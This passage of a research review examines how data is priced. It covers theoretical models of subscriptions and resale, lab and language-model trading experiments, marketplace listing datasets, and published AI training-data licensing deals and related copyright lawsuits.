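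To test these predictions, Liu and colleagues collected listings from Datarade, an online marketplace for business data. The earlier version of the paper covers 3,683 products listed in spring 2023. Sellers offered 46% of them for a one-time fee and over 90% on subscription or usage-based terms. The published 2025 version covers 3,206 products from 445 sellers and reports that 64% were offered for one-time purchase and 81% under monthly or yearly licenses.

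Liu and colleagues infer that at least half of the sellers have considerable power over prices, but the listings do not fully support this. More than a third of the products in the earlier sample were priced by usage, and a customer who pays per record and keeps the records has in effect made a one-time purchase. About half of the products in the later sample were offered both under license and for outright purchase. A customer who buys outright stops paying, so the seller no longer bears the full cost of supplying that customer's competitors.

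The correlations mostly have the predicted signs. In the earlier sample, a seller with two rounds of venture funding was 5.2 percentage points less likely than one with a single round to offer a one-time purchase, and 7.5 points more likely to offer a yearly license. Older sellers also tended to prefer subscriptions. Data for fast-changing industries was more often available for a one-time fee. Liu and colleagues estimated the size of each product's market by counting the public companies in industries whose annual reports resembled the product's description. Products with a 10% larger market were 1.4 points more likely to have a monthly license, but market size had no clear relationship with one-time purchase.

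The number of funding rounds accounts for only about 1% of the variation in how sellers charge. Liu and colleagues say their results don't establish causation. Investors may prefer companies that already have subscription income, in which case subscriptions would lead to funding. An older company has also had more time to build the systems for regular updates, whether or not it worries about commitment.

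Falling prices for one-time sales would be more direct evidence, but Datarade rarely lists prices. Liu and colleagues looked at growth instead, because a seller whose data loses value as it spreads should find it harder to expand. In the earlier version, data companies did gain value more slowly between funding rounds than other start-ups in related industries. Google searches for types of data also grew more slowly than searches for technologies on *MIT Technology Review*'s annual list of breakthroughs. The search comparison is not very informative, since editors probably choose technologies for the list partly because interest in them is rising.

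### Several offers or one at a time

A seller that can offer a choice of datasets may not need a subscription. Li (2025), in *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment*, studies a broker who sells lists of consumers to a producer and can always make another offer. Only the producer knows its production cost.

Suppose the broker has details of ten consumers who would pay up to 60 for the product and ten who would pay up to 30. The producer's cost per unit is either 20 or 40, and anyone with a consumer's details can charge that consumer the most they would pay. The full list is worth 500 to a low-cost producer and 200 to a high-cost one, who can't profitably serve the second group. A short list with only the first group is worth 400 to the low-cost producer and 200 to the high-cost one.

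The broker can offer the full list at 300 and the short list at 200. A low-cost producer gains 200 after paying for either list and takes the full one, while a high-cost producer takes the short one. If fewer than half of producers have low costs, no other menu earns more. Every producer buys immediately, so no one is left to receive a better offer later, and the broker loses nothing by being unable to commit.

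The outcome is much less certain if the broker can offer only one list at a time. Suppose it offers the full list first. A buyer who refuses is probably a high-cost producer, who will pay 200 for either list. If a patient low-cost producer expects the next offer to be the full list at 200, it will pay no more than 200 today. If it expects the short list, waiting is worth less to it, and it will pay up to 300. The broker earns 200 from the high-cost producer either way, so both expectations are reasonable.

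Li proves that if both sides are patient enough, the broker can earn any amount between what the best single offer would bring and what it could get with full commitment. A broker known for sticking to the profitable sequence has a reason to continue, because after one departure buyers would expect low prices from then on. Two brokers with the same data and the same kind of customers could therefore charge different prices for years.

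In Li's model, the producer has no competitors who might buy the same list. A menu therefore solves the problem of better offers later, but it wouldn't reassure the 50 firms that lose money whenever the seller supplies another competitor.

### When buyers can resell

Liu and colleagues assume that buyers never resell, on the grounds that most data contracts forbid it. Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun (2020), in *Reselling Information*, ask what happens when buyers are free to resell. Suppose a file is worth 100 to each of two companies, whether or not the other has it. The owner negotiates with each company separately and splits the gain equally with it. Without resale, the owner earns 50 from each.

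If the first company to buy the file can resell it, the second can get it from either that company or the owner. Each seller would rather accept a low price than lose the sale, so the price falls almost to zero if the parties meet often. Neither company then wants to buy first, and the owner may earn almost nothing.

The owner can earn more by refusing to deal with the second company until the first has bought. The first company then can't get a cheap copy by waiting, so it pays 50. The refusal is believable because the owner and the second company together expect to gain more by waiting than by trading immediately. The owner expects the 50, and the second company expects to get the file almost free afterward. But the owner can do this only once. Ali and colleagues prove that, in every equilibrium of their basic model, resale limits the owner to the income from a single buyer, even with a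 hundred buyers.

In their solution, the owner takes payment before releasing the file by selling one of the two companies a token that has no use of its own. Everyone expects the company without the token to buy the file first and pay 50, while the company with the token waits for a cheap copy. The token is therefore worth about 50, and the owner again earns 100 in total. With a hundred buyers, the owner would sell 99 tokens. Nobody has to make a binding promise, but all the buyers have to understand and expect this unusual arrangement.

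### Sharing the income from resale

Resale can also raise the owner's income if each buyer can resell to someone further along without competition. *Incentivizing Data Trading via Profit Reallocation* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a chain in which the owner sells to player 1, who processes the data and sells it to player 2, and so on. Each seller posts a price to the next player, and if that player refuses, trade stops there.

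Only the player itself knows what the data is worth to it after processing costs, but everyone knows how likely each value is given the previous player's value. Working backward from the last player gives each player's strategy. The last player buys if the price is no more than its value, and each earlier player buys if the price is no more than its value plus the income it expects from resale. Ma and colleagues show that there is always a sequential equilibrium of this form, in which each player does the best it can at every stage given what it has learned so far.

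In a simple chain with two buyers, suppose both players value the data at v, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Player 1 knows v and can resell the data at that price, so it will pay up to 2v. The owner doesn't know v and earns the most on average by charging 100, which player 1 accepts half the time. Without resale, the owner would charge 50 and earn half as much.

In this equilibrium, the owner benefits from resale because player 1 pays in advance for the chance to resell. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, motivate their work by saying that sellers don't benefit from later resales. The problem here is that the owner sets a price too high for any player 1 with a value below 50.

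They propose to fix this by having the platform divide the price of each sale in fixed proportions among everyone earlier in the chain. The table compares the usual arrangement with equal sharing, where the owner receives half of what player 2 pays.

| | Seller keeps the whole price | Equal sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's price | 100 | 64.3 |
| Chance that the data sells | 50% | 57% |
| Owner's average income | 50 | 57.1 |
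| Player 1's average gain | 25 | 24.5 |
| Total average gain | 75 | 81.6 |

Sharing helps here because player 1 knows more than the owner about what the data will sell for later. With a share of the resale price, the owner earns more when v is high and can charge less at the start. If player 2's value were also spread from 0 to 100 but independent of player 1's, sharing would not change the owner's average earnings in this chain. The owner would cut its price from 62.5 to 50 and get the 12.5 back, on average, from resale.

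Ma and colleagues prove that sharing never prevents a trade if processed data is always worth more than it cost to process and values scale up in proportion along the chain. They also simulated chains of five sales in which each player's value was close to the previous one's. Equal sharing raised the number of sales by 120% and total welfare by 50% on average across four sets of assumptions about values. The welfare gain ranged from 12%, in a case where neither condition held, to 104%.

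The platform has to observe every sale, its price and the order in which the data changed hands, but traders can gain by hiding this information. If v is 80, player 1 keeps only 40 from a resale on the platform. If it sells the data privately for 60, it keeps all 60 and player 2 saves 20. Player 1 could also open a second account, transfer the data there for free and sell it from that account. The platform would then divide the 80 among three accounts, and player 1, who owns two of them, would receive 53.3 instead of 40.

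Ma and colleagues leave such tactics to future work, arguing that traders on a platform rarely know each other well enough to collude, but a trader who opens a second account needs no accomplice. Ma and colleagues also suggest tracking the chain of sales with tools such as blockchain, but a shared ledger records only the sales people enter. A private sale of a renamed or slightly altered copy would be as hard for the platform to detect as for the buyers in Liu and colleagues' model.

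## Experiments with human and software traders

Laboratory experiments can test predictions about hidden price limits because the experimenter assigns the limits. A buyer with a limit of 70 who pays 50 earns 20 points, which the experimenter converts into cash. Paying more than 70 would cost the buyer money, so the assigned limit works like a real reservation price.

### Sealed offers in the laboratory

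Roy Radner and Andrew Schotter ran eight such experiments for *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* (1989). Sealed offers have so many equilibria that Radner and Schotter had no single theoretical prediction to test. Their participants captured a large portion of the possible gains, and on average their offers followed straight-line formulas like those of Chatterjee and Samuelson.

The follow-up project's summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, lists several puzzles. In longer experiments, offers began to form steps: people wrote the same price over a range of limits, then jumped to another. Buyers and sellers behaved differently. People who negotiated face to face did better than people using any other method. The steps resemble the equilibria in which all trade happens at one price, so practice may not lead people to the most efficient equilibrium.

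When limits are evenly spread, the straight-line formulas are simple and as efficient as any equilibrium can be, so it is hard to tell whether people are drawn to their simplicity or their efficiency. Possajennikov and Saran (2023), in *(In)efficiency in private value bargaining with naive players*, studied a game whose efficient equilibrium takes more coordination. In their main setting, the seller's limit was 10 or 70 and the buyer's was 30 or 90, each with equal probability. Every worthwhile trade would happen if traders with limits of 10 and 30 all wrote 30 and traders with limits of 70 and 90 all wrote 70.

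In the experiment, 272 students played 40 rounds with a random partner each time. The table shows how often pairs traded in the main setting.

| Seller's limit | Buyer's limit | Gain from trade | Pairs that traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 80 | 85% |
| 70 | 90 | 20 | 55% |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 44% |
| 70 | 30 | −40 | 1.5% |

By this report's own calculation, these pairs captured about 73% of the possible gains. A fixed price of 50 would have captured 67%, so the students did only slightly better than a rule that ignores their limits. One possible reason is that traders with limits of 30 and 70 earn nothing in the efficient equilibrium. In a second setting, everyone could profit from an efficient equilibrium, but the students still captured only about 80%.

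Possajennikov and Saran found that a learning model explained the offers better than any equilibrium did. People often repeated what had worked before and gradually adjusted toward more profitable offers. In some sessions, participants had a 25% chance of facing a computer that always offered its true limit. In theory, this could make people shade their offers more to take advantage of the computer, but their shading didn't clearly change.

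*Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* (Parco and Murphy, 2012) reports that people also shade their offers under the subsidized mediator's rule described earlier, even though shading under that rule can lose a trade and never improves the price.

In an earlier experiment with this rule, people kept shading their offers, perhaps because they didn't understand the payments. Parco and Murphy therefore told their 40 students explicitly that their own offers affected only whether they traded, but the students still shaded them. So a data marketplace that adopts a truthful auction may not get truthful bids, at least from people new to it.

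Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) found in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* that people who could talk before making offers captured more of the gains from trade than any equilibrium allows, especially when they talked face to face. Pairs used the conversation to agree on a single price that reflected both of their limits.

This result is surprising because Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to every trading procedure, including conversation. Traders who cared only about their own profit could not have exceeded its limit, so some of these participants must have been more candid than was profitable. Privately negotiated data licenses are probably more like these conversations than like sealed offers, although a company's negotiator may be less candid than a laboratory participant.

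In Comola and Fafchamps's *Experimental Evidence on Covert Bargaining Markets* (2025), participants made several deals while keeping their bids hidden from each other. Bargaining doubled efficiency compared with a procedure without it, but some gains were still lost because buyers bargained harder than sellers and some people held out for too large a share of a gain whose size they didn't know.

### People who trade information

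In a few experiments, people have bought and sold information. Sunder (1992), in *Market for Information*, had participants trade an asset with an uncertain dividend and let them buy information about the dividend. When a fixed number of copies went to the highest bidders, the price of the information fell toward zero.

This happens because informed traders reveal what they know by trading. If they bid the asset up, everyone else can infer that the dividend is high without paying to find out. When Sunder fixed the price of the information instead, the number of buyers adjusted. Most of the models above assume that a company learns nothing from a competitor's purchase. That assumption is safer for a retailer's private forecast than for a trading signal.

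In *Competitive Pricing of Information*, sellers offered forecasts, and buyers had to judge how reliable these were from past forecasts about another market. Prices were higher when the forecasts were unreliable, as the theory behind the experiment predicted. When a few sellers of unreliable forecasts competed, they charged more than a single seller did.

This makes sense if buyers combine forecasts. A buyer with one perfect forecast has no use for a second, so sellers of perfect forecasts have to undercut each other. But a buyer may want two noisy forecasts if their errors are independent, because they are more accurate together. Adding a competitor can therefore raise or lower the price of data, depending on whether the two products are complements or substitutes.

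Theory did less well when buyers could resell. *Two experiments on trading information goods in a network* compared networks with and without a closed loop of trading links, which gives the information more than one route to a buyer. Theory predicts a lower price for the first sale in the network with the loop, but that price tended to be higher there, and experience could widen the gap. Buyers in models such as that of Ali and colleagues foresee that a cheap copy will be available later, but the participants didn't act as if they foresaw this.

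In some experiments, people sell their own data, so their limits are their own rather than assigned. Benndorf and Normann (2018), in *The Willingness to Sell Personal Data*, actually bought participants' data and found that about one person in six refused to sell, while a similar share sold for €2.50 or less. Those willing to sell asked for an average of €15 for their contact details. An even spread of limits would describe these people poorly. Those who refused resemble the participants with arbitrarily high privacy costs in Ghosh and Roth's proof, for whom no auction can work.

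The lowest price a person will accept can also depend on how much the buyer stands to earn. In *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data*, people were less willing to share psychometric data, and asked for more money, when the experiment highlighted that the recipient could profit by reselling it. The larger number of recipients did not explain the effect. Models such as *Share* set a seller's lowest price by the cost of lost privacy, which does not depend on the buyer's profit.

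### Language models in a double auction

Researchers have begun to repeat the classic experiments with language models as traders. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), agents alternated offers under the rules of eBay's Best Offer system, and even the strongest agents missed some of the possible gains from trade. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) tested a whole market, a double auction in which buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade occurs as soon as a bid and an ask meet.

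The market has 11 buyers and 11 sellers of a generic good, not data. The price limits on each side run from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of $0.25, and each agent knows only its own limit. Supply equals demand at a price of $2.00, with six trades per round. The economist Vernon Smith found in 1962 that human traders in such a market come close to the predicted price within a few rounds.

Struski and colleagues ran the market ten times each with GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives averages for the first and fifth rounds. Dispersion measures how far prices typically were from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

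| Traders | Trades | Average price | Dispersion | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6, then 3.5 | $2.00, then $1.82 | 20.1%, then 15.6% | 47%, then 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5, then 6.2 | $2.33, then $2.13 | 27.6%, then 11.7% | 79%, then 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4, then 4.1 | $1.94, then $2.24 | 24.7%, then 28.1% | 83%, then 72% |
| People (Smith, 1962) | 5, then 6 | $1.80, then $2.03 | 11.8%, then 3.5% | Not given |

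Only GPT-5.4 mini steadily approached the predicted price. GPT-5.4 matched it exactly in the first round but lost more than half of the possible gains. An average price near the prediction is therefore weak evidence that a market works well.

The number of trades can also be misleading. Five trades are enough to capture all the gains, because the sixth would be between a buyer and a seller who both have a limit of $2.00 and would gain nothing. Gemini's agents made 5.4 trades in the first round and still lost 17% of the gains, so some of the wrong agents were trading. If a buyer with a limit of $1.75 buys from the cheapest seller, for example, a buyer with a higher limit may be left without a partner.

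GPT-5.4's agents lost gains mainly by holding out for better prices. Most improvements to an offer were one cent, and these agents usually waited to trade until the gap between the best bid and the best ask had almost closed. Gemini's agents would accept a gap of about $0.50. A round lasted at most 300 turns, and closing a gap of $1 in one-cent steps takes 100 improvements. The instructions mentioned a cap on orders but not its size, so the agents had little basis for judging the risk of waiting. Struski and colleagues concede that longer rounds might produce more trades, but they count slowness as inefficiency.

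GPT-5.4's agents also did little to hide their limits. Once one side had posted the first offer, agents on the other side almost always opened at exactly their own limit, though they could have asked for a better price. In Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium, a seller with a limit of 30 asks for 45. A model that assumes this kind of strategic shading would give the wrong opening offers for these agents, but assuming honest offers would not account for how long they then hold out.

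The price prediction wouldn't carry over to data. Each seller in this market has one unit per round, but a seller with a $0.75 limit who owned a data file could sell copies to all 11 buyers.

### A simulated data marketplace

In *LLM-based Multi-Agent System for Simulating Strategic and Goal-Oriented Data Marketplaces*, Sashihara, Fujita and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which language models trade data. Each buyer has a goal, such as predicting the results of basketball games, and a budget of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 units. At each step, a buyer can plan, search, buy, analyze what it has bought, wait or leave. Sellers can update a dataset, change its price, offer a new one, wait or leave.

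The simulation began with 10 buyers and 5 sellers, each with one dataset. New agents joined at a rate that rose with recent sales. After 40 steps, 1,149 buyers and 1,144 sellers had taken part and made 3,014 transactions. Sashihara and colleagues compared the results with 6,826 transactions made from May 2022 to June 2025 on Ocean Protocol, a system for trading data through a blockchain.

| Pattern | Simulation | Ocean Protocol |
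|---|---|---|
| Sales per dataset (power-law exponent) | 2.58 | 2.30 |
| Trading links per participant (power-law exponent) | 2.26 | 2.08 |
| Purchases per buyer (power-law exponent) | 11.84 | 1.06 |
| Persistence of trading volume (autocorrelation) | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The exponent describes how quickly large counts become rare. The simulation came close on the first two patterns, in which a few datasets and sellers account for much of the trade. But no simulated buyer made more than 10 purchases, while some on Ocean Protocol made more than 500. Repeat purchases of the same dataset were also much rarer in the simulation than in the real market.

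The match in sales per dataset may have little to do with the agents' reasoning. On average, half of the new buyers received goals based on the best-selling datasets, so early success led to more sales. Many simple models with this kind of feedback produce a few large winners.

Matching purchase counts is almost no evidence that the prices are realistic. If buyers only check whether a dataset fits their goal and budget, doubling every price and budget leaves the counts unchanged. The Ocean Protocol records include prices, but none of the five measures in the comparison uses them. A separate language model set the initial prices when it wrote the dataset descriptions, and sellers were instructed to do nothing unless they had a clear reason to act. By the end, nearly 80% of sellers' actions were to do nothing.

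The buyers also have no assigned reservation prices. Unlike Struski and colleagues, an analyst therefore could not calculate how much of the possible gains the buyers captured, even with a full record of the simulated prices.

### When the program contains the answer

An experiment tests behavior only if the traders can depart from the prediction. Struski and colleagues' agents could have settled at $2.00 but usually didn't. The simulations of *Share* and of Mi and colleagues' bargaining platform don't test behavior, because they compute an assumed equilibrium with traders programmed to follow the theory.

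In *Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) run one test whose result was not determined in advance and one simulation whose results mostly follow from its assumptions. In their Stackelberg game, sellers set prices first and buyers then choose what to buy. Both sides see estimates of how much each dataset would improve a buyer's language model, and the sellers also know the buyers' budgets.

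A buyer won't pay more than the improvement is worth to it or more than the money it has left. The seller's best price always equals one of the buyers' limits, as in the marketplace that Ray Chaudhury and colleagues modeled.

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues tested whether estimates of the data's usefulness help buyers choose. They trained three small language models on examples bought in simulated markets for math, medical and physical reasoning data. The models generally performed better when buyers used the estimates than when buyers valued every example equally or at random. The estimates could have proved useless, so this result is evidence for them, though not for the prices.

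The pricing simulation had two buyers and ten sellers over 100 periods. Under Fairshare prices, sellers earned the most throughout, and the richer buyer also ended up with the highest total gain. The poorer buyer did better at first under methods that set lower prices, but did worse later as sellers left the market.

Sellers left because of an assumed rule that a seller paid a fraction of the Fairshare price stays for the next period with a probability equal to that fraction. A seller paid 90% of the Fairshare price each period has about a 35% chance of remaining after ten periods. Prices below the Fairshare price therefore drive sellers out of the market regardless of their costs.

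Zhang, Jiao and colleagues illustrate the buyer's choice with a dataset worth 2 to a buyer that can spend 1 per period and has a discount factor of 0.95. The gains that follow are this reference's own calculations. Under the assumed rule, the buyer gains a total of 20 by paying the full price of 1 every period, but only 7.6 by paying 0.9. If the seller would instead stay for any price of at least 0.5, the buyer could pay 0.5 and gain 30. The rule in effect raises the seller's reservation price to the most the buyer can pay.

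The result also requires the buyer's budget to be smaller than the data's value, which Zhang, Jiao and colleagues assume. If the data were worth 1 and the budget 2, the full price would be 1 and the buyer would never gain anything by paying it. The buyer would do better to take the data once without paying and lose the seller.

Even if sellers behaved this way, the pricing rule would still depend on the transparency that the model assumes, because a seller who slightly overestimates a buyer's limit loses the sale, and buyers have a reason to understate their budgets. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues leave the case of incomplete information to future work.

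The estimates are hard to share before a sale. The method with the best balance of cost and performance measures how each training example would change the buyer's model, so someone needs access to both the model and the data before the buyer pays.

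## What marketplace listings and licensing contracts show

Outside the laboratory, nobody assigns buyers and sellers their price limits, so researchers have to rely on sellers' catalogs and whatever becomes public about privately negotiated contracts. The catalogs list thousands of data products but don't show whether anyone bought them. The contracts are actual sales, but the parties keep most of the prices secret.

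### Which sellers show a price

*DaDaDa* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 16,147 listings from nine marketplaces. Of these, 6,706 are free and 4,510 have no listed price, so the buyer has to negotiate one. Only 4,929, about 30%, show a price.

| Marketplace | Free | Negotiated | Price shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datarade | 0 | 2,410 | 1,986 |
| AWS Data Exchange | 2,096 | 0 | 1,606 |
| Snowflake | 2,348 | 0 | 237 |
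| Databricks | 1,610 | 394 | 0 |
| Zhejiang Big Data Exchange | 0 | 5 | 833 |
| Canton Data Exchange | 0 | 778 | 14 |
| Beijing International Data Exchange | 510 | 0 | 202 |
| Guiyang Global Big Data Exchange | 142 | 476 | 51 |
| Shanghai Data Exchange | 0 | 447 | 0 |

Two more listings in Beijing belong to a paid category but show no price.

Whether a product shows a price depends heavily on where the seller lists it. In Shanghai, buyers have to negotiate the price of all 447 products, while in the neighboring province of Zhejiang, 99% of products show a price. Sellers in the two places probably don't differ enough in their patience or in what they know about buyers to explain this gap. A rule or custom of each exchange is a likelier cause, though Sun and colleagues don't investigate it.

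In most of the models, the modeler decides whether the seller posts a price or bargains. Lyu and colleagues, for instance, assume that suppliers on an exchange set prices, which fits Zhejiang's catalog much better than Shanghai's. Hossain and Chen study fixed prices, and these fit AWS, where every paid product shows a price.

The 30% figure also depends on how Sun and colleagues chose their marketplaces. They started with 60 and kept the 20 that let a program read their catalogs for free. Of those, nine covered at least eight product categories and provided at least 70% of the details they wanted to record, such as update frequency and the countries covered.

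A marketplace that hides its catalog from outsiders probably hides its prices too, so requiring an open catalog is likely to make data markets look more transparent than they are. The variety requirement may have overstated transparency even more, because it excluded Advaneo, a marketplace with about 2.4 million products, mostly data from connected devices. *What Is the Price of Data?* (Azcoitia, Iordanou and Laoutaris, 2021) found that only one of the 198,743 products then on Advaneo cost anything. If that is still roughly true, including Advaneo would have cut the share of listings with a price from 30% to 0.2%.

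Azcoitia and colleagues suspect that commercial marketplaces list free data to attract their first buyers, who then attract sellers of paid data. A free listing is therefore weak evidence that the data is worthless or that its owner would give away other data. About half of the paid products in DaDaDa show a price.

### Asking prices and sales

A seller who lists a file at $2,000 would presumably accept that price, so the seller's reservation price is at most $2,000, but it could be $1,900 or zero. The listing doesn't show the most that buyers would pay unless someone buys the file, and the catalogs don't record purchases. A table of average prices gives a $10,000 file that nobody bought the same weight as one that a hundred companies bought.

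The averages also give more weight to sellers with many products. One company, Techsalerator, has 644 of the listings in DaDaDa, so its pricing counts as much as that of hundreds of small sellers.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that private discounts, bundles and custom contracts usually don't appear in public listings. Discounts affect which model applies as well as how much buyers pay. A list price is a take-it-or-leave-it offer if nobody gets a discount, but an opening demand in a negotiation if large customers routinely pay less. A catalog doesn't show the difference, so the prices in the 4,929 listings that include one may not all be posted prices in the sense that the theory requires.

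DaDaDa also records prices at only one point in time. Liu and colleagues, who used Datarade listings to study subscriptions, predict that the price of a one-time sale falls as the seller supplies more firms. Testing that prediction would require prices for the same products over several years. Sun and colleagues plan to update DaDaDa regularly, which would make it possible to test the prediction on asking prices, but still not on the prices buyers pay.

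### What predicts an asking price

Azcoitia and colleagues made the first large measurements of data marketplace prices. They found 4,162 products with a clear price, from 443 sellers. Subscriptions had a median price of $1,417 a month and a maximum of $150,000 a month. One-time purchases had a median price of $2,176 and a maximum of $500,000.

The median one-time purchase costs about as much as six or seven weeks at the median subscription price, but the two medians are for different products. Subscriptions mostly cover live data, while one-time purchases mostly cover files that don't change.

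Many products under $100 a month were cleaned-up versions of public data. One seller offered a compilation of the quarterly reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Anyone can download those reports without paying, so the seller can charge only for the work it saves the buyer. By contrast, the median price of telecommunications data on AWS was 2.6 times the overall median.

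*Understanding the Price of Data in Commercial Data Marketplaces* (Azcoitia, Iordanou and Laoutaris, 2023), a later version of the study, uses statistical models to predict asking prices from the listings. The best model accounted for 84% of the variation in the logarithm of price, and about two thirds of its accuracy came from the data's content and volume. Volume was the only feature that predicted price well across all kinds of data. Update rate was important for financial and health data, while prices for marketing data depended more on exact locations and on whether a buyer could link records about the same person.

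Sun and colleagues obtained a similar figure, 83%, on their newer listings, but their model's price estimates were still rough. Its average error corresponds to a factor of about 2.2, so it might price a $1,000 product at $450 or $2,200. When they trained models on eight marketplaces and tested them on Snowflake, even the smallest average error was a factor of about 4.5. The 83% is high partly because asking prices run from cents per query to $100,000 a year, and a model can explain much of that range just from whether a product is sold by the query or by the year.

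Both research teams also tried to identify which features matter most. Sun and colleagues conclude that the product's written description is by far the most important. Yet their model accounted for 78% of the variation without any text, compared with 83% with it. Much of the information in the descriptions probably overlaps with other fields, such as the category and pricing method.

Neither team let its models use the sellers' names. This prevents a model from memorizing what each company charges, but the results therefore can't show whether a seller's reputation raises its prices. Buyers of medical data in China used reputation as a guide, and the marketplace Dawex lists it among its ten criteria for estimating a price, according to Zhang and colleagues.

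Asking prices can be predictable without reflecting what buyers would pay. Sun and colleagues built DaDaDa partly so that sellers can base their prices on those of similar products. If sellers already do this, a program can learn their pricing habits from the listings even if few buyers accept the prices.

### Contracts with published terms

Contracts between AI developers and the owners of text, images or video can be worth hundreds of times as much as the most expensive listing. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) compiled 73 publicly known deals and found no published amount for 57. Four of the 73 are legal disputes, such as *The New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI. Without those, 53 of 69 deals, or more than three quarters, have no published amount.

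The table gives some of the reported terms. The figure for News Corp and Meta comes from *The Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, as cited in Davies (2026), *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*. The other terms come from company statements, filings and news reports that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas collected.

| Seller | Buyer | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years, in cash and credits |
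| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million a year for three years |
| Reddit | Google | About $60 million a year |
| *The New York Times* | Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| Dotdash Meredith | OpenAI | At least $16 million a year, plus a variable amount |
| HarperCollins | Microsoft | $5,000 per book, half of it for the author |
| Freepik | Unnamed AI companies | About $6 million for some 200 million images |

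These amounts are hard to compare. OpenAI pays News Corp partly in credits for OpenAI's own services. A dollar of credit probably costs OpenAI less than a dollar to provide, and it may be worth less than a dollar to a publisher that wouldn't otherwise have bought the service. The amounts Jia and colleagues found total $677 million, but that figure combines five years of payments to News Corp with one year of payments to Reddit.

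The two collections also disagree about some payments. Jia and colleagues list Amazon's payments to *The New York Times* and OpenAI's to Dotdash Meredith as undisclosed, but Oderinwale and Kazlauskas give figures for both, so an "undisclosed" price may be one that a particular team didn't find. For HarperCollins, Jia and colleagues give $2,500 per book, which matches the author's half of the $5,000.

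Some deals are barely public. Davies reports that Condé Nast's former chief executive revealed its agreement with Meta at an internal meeting of about 5,000 people, and that two people familiar with the matter confirmed this. People Inc., formerly Dotdash Meredith, reported $52.7 million in quarterly revenue from "licensing and other" and named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors, but its investors cannot tell how much Meta pays.

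Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe their collection as incomplete but representative, though nobody can check whether it is representative while most contracts remain private. Jia and colleagues are more cautious, saying that their list probably leans toward large, English-language and American deals, and that confidentiality keeps them from publishing terms even when they know them. The published amounts may also be higher than typical ones, because a publicly traded company has more reason to tell its investors about a large payment than a small one.

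### Little sign of exclusive licenses

Many of the models depend on whether a seller can promise not to supply a buyer's competitors. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas mark only three of their 24 main entries as exclusive. Two are investments in companies (the sale of 49% of Scale AI and Salesforce's purchase of Informatica). The third is News Corp's contract with OpenAI, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas say that this kind of exclusivity raises the price.

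However, News Corp later licensed its content to Meta too, so its contract with OpenAI must have allowed at least some sales to other AI developers. That leaves no clear example of an exclusive data license among the 24 entries.

News Corp's contracts with OpenAI and Meta are each worth roughly $50 million a year. If OpenAI's access had greatly reduced the value of the same articles to Meta, Meta's later contract should have been much cheaper. The comparison is rough, since $50 million is the most Meta will pay, OpenAI pays partly in credits, and the two companies may have bought different rights. Still, it doesn't support models in which each extra buyer sharply lowers the price. News may be more like the weather forecast in Liu and colleagues' paper, which stays useful when others have it, than like a trading signal.

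The Associated Press, a news agency that earns most of its revenue from licensing, has also sold to several competing developers. It licensed its archive to OpenAI in 2023, in January 2025 agreed to supply Google with a live feed, and in November 2026 sold election polling data to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026). It has since announced an agreement with Apple (The Associated Press, *AP news is now available through Siri AI*, 2026).

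### Scraping and lawsuits as alternatives to a deal

In bargaining theory, the price depends on what each side gets if the talks fail. A company that can't agree on a price for a machine has to do without it, but an AI developer that can't agree with a publisher may still be able to scrape the articles (copy them from the web with an automated program). The publisher can then sue the developer.

A made-up example shows how these alternatives affect the price. Suppose a publisher's archive is worth 20 to a developer. If the developer scrapes it, the publisher will sue. A court that rules for the publisher will award it 12, and each side will spend 1 on lawyers. If both sides give the publisher a 50% chance of winning, then

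developer's expected cost of scraping = 0.5 × 12 + 1 = 7,

publisher's expected gain from suing = 0.5 × 12 − 1 = 5.

The developer will pay up to 7 for a license and the publisher will accept no less than 5, so Nash's rule gives a price of 6. The archive's value isn't part of the calculation, so the price would still be 6 if that value rose from 20 to 40. If the publisher's chance of winning fell to 10%, their limits would be 2.2 and 0.2, and the price would fall to 1.2.

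Now suppose the two sides disagree about the law. The publisher thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and wants at least 7.4. The developer puts the publisher's chance at 30% and will pay at most 4.6. They can't agree on a price, even though a lawsuit will cost them 2 in legal fees, because they don't share a common prior about the court's decision. Hidden valuations play no part, since both sides know exactly what the archive is worth.

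The disagreement is about fair use, the American legal doctrine that allows limited use of copyrighted work without permission. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI at the end of 2023, and News Corp signed its contract a few months later. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licensing deals, thinks the *Times* sued quickly because it already had a $100 million agreement with Google and knew what its content was worth (The Media Copilot, *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*, 2026).

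Some lawsuits end in a license, as when the Brazilian newspaper *Folha* settled its case against OpenAI by signing an agreement with the company (Tobitt, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, 2026). Tobitt counts around a dozen claims against OpenAI and about six against the search company Perplexity. Several news publishers have also sued Anthropic in Canada, according to *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario* (Editor and Publisher, 2026).

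Settlements also give sellers a figure to cite. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and book publishers about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per work, to end a case over unauthorized use of their books. HarperCollins had already obtained $5,000 per book from Microsoft without a lawsuit. But Microsoft paid for the right to train on the books, whereas Anthropic's settlement, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note, requires it to delete data.

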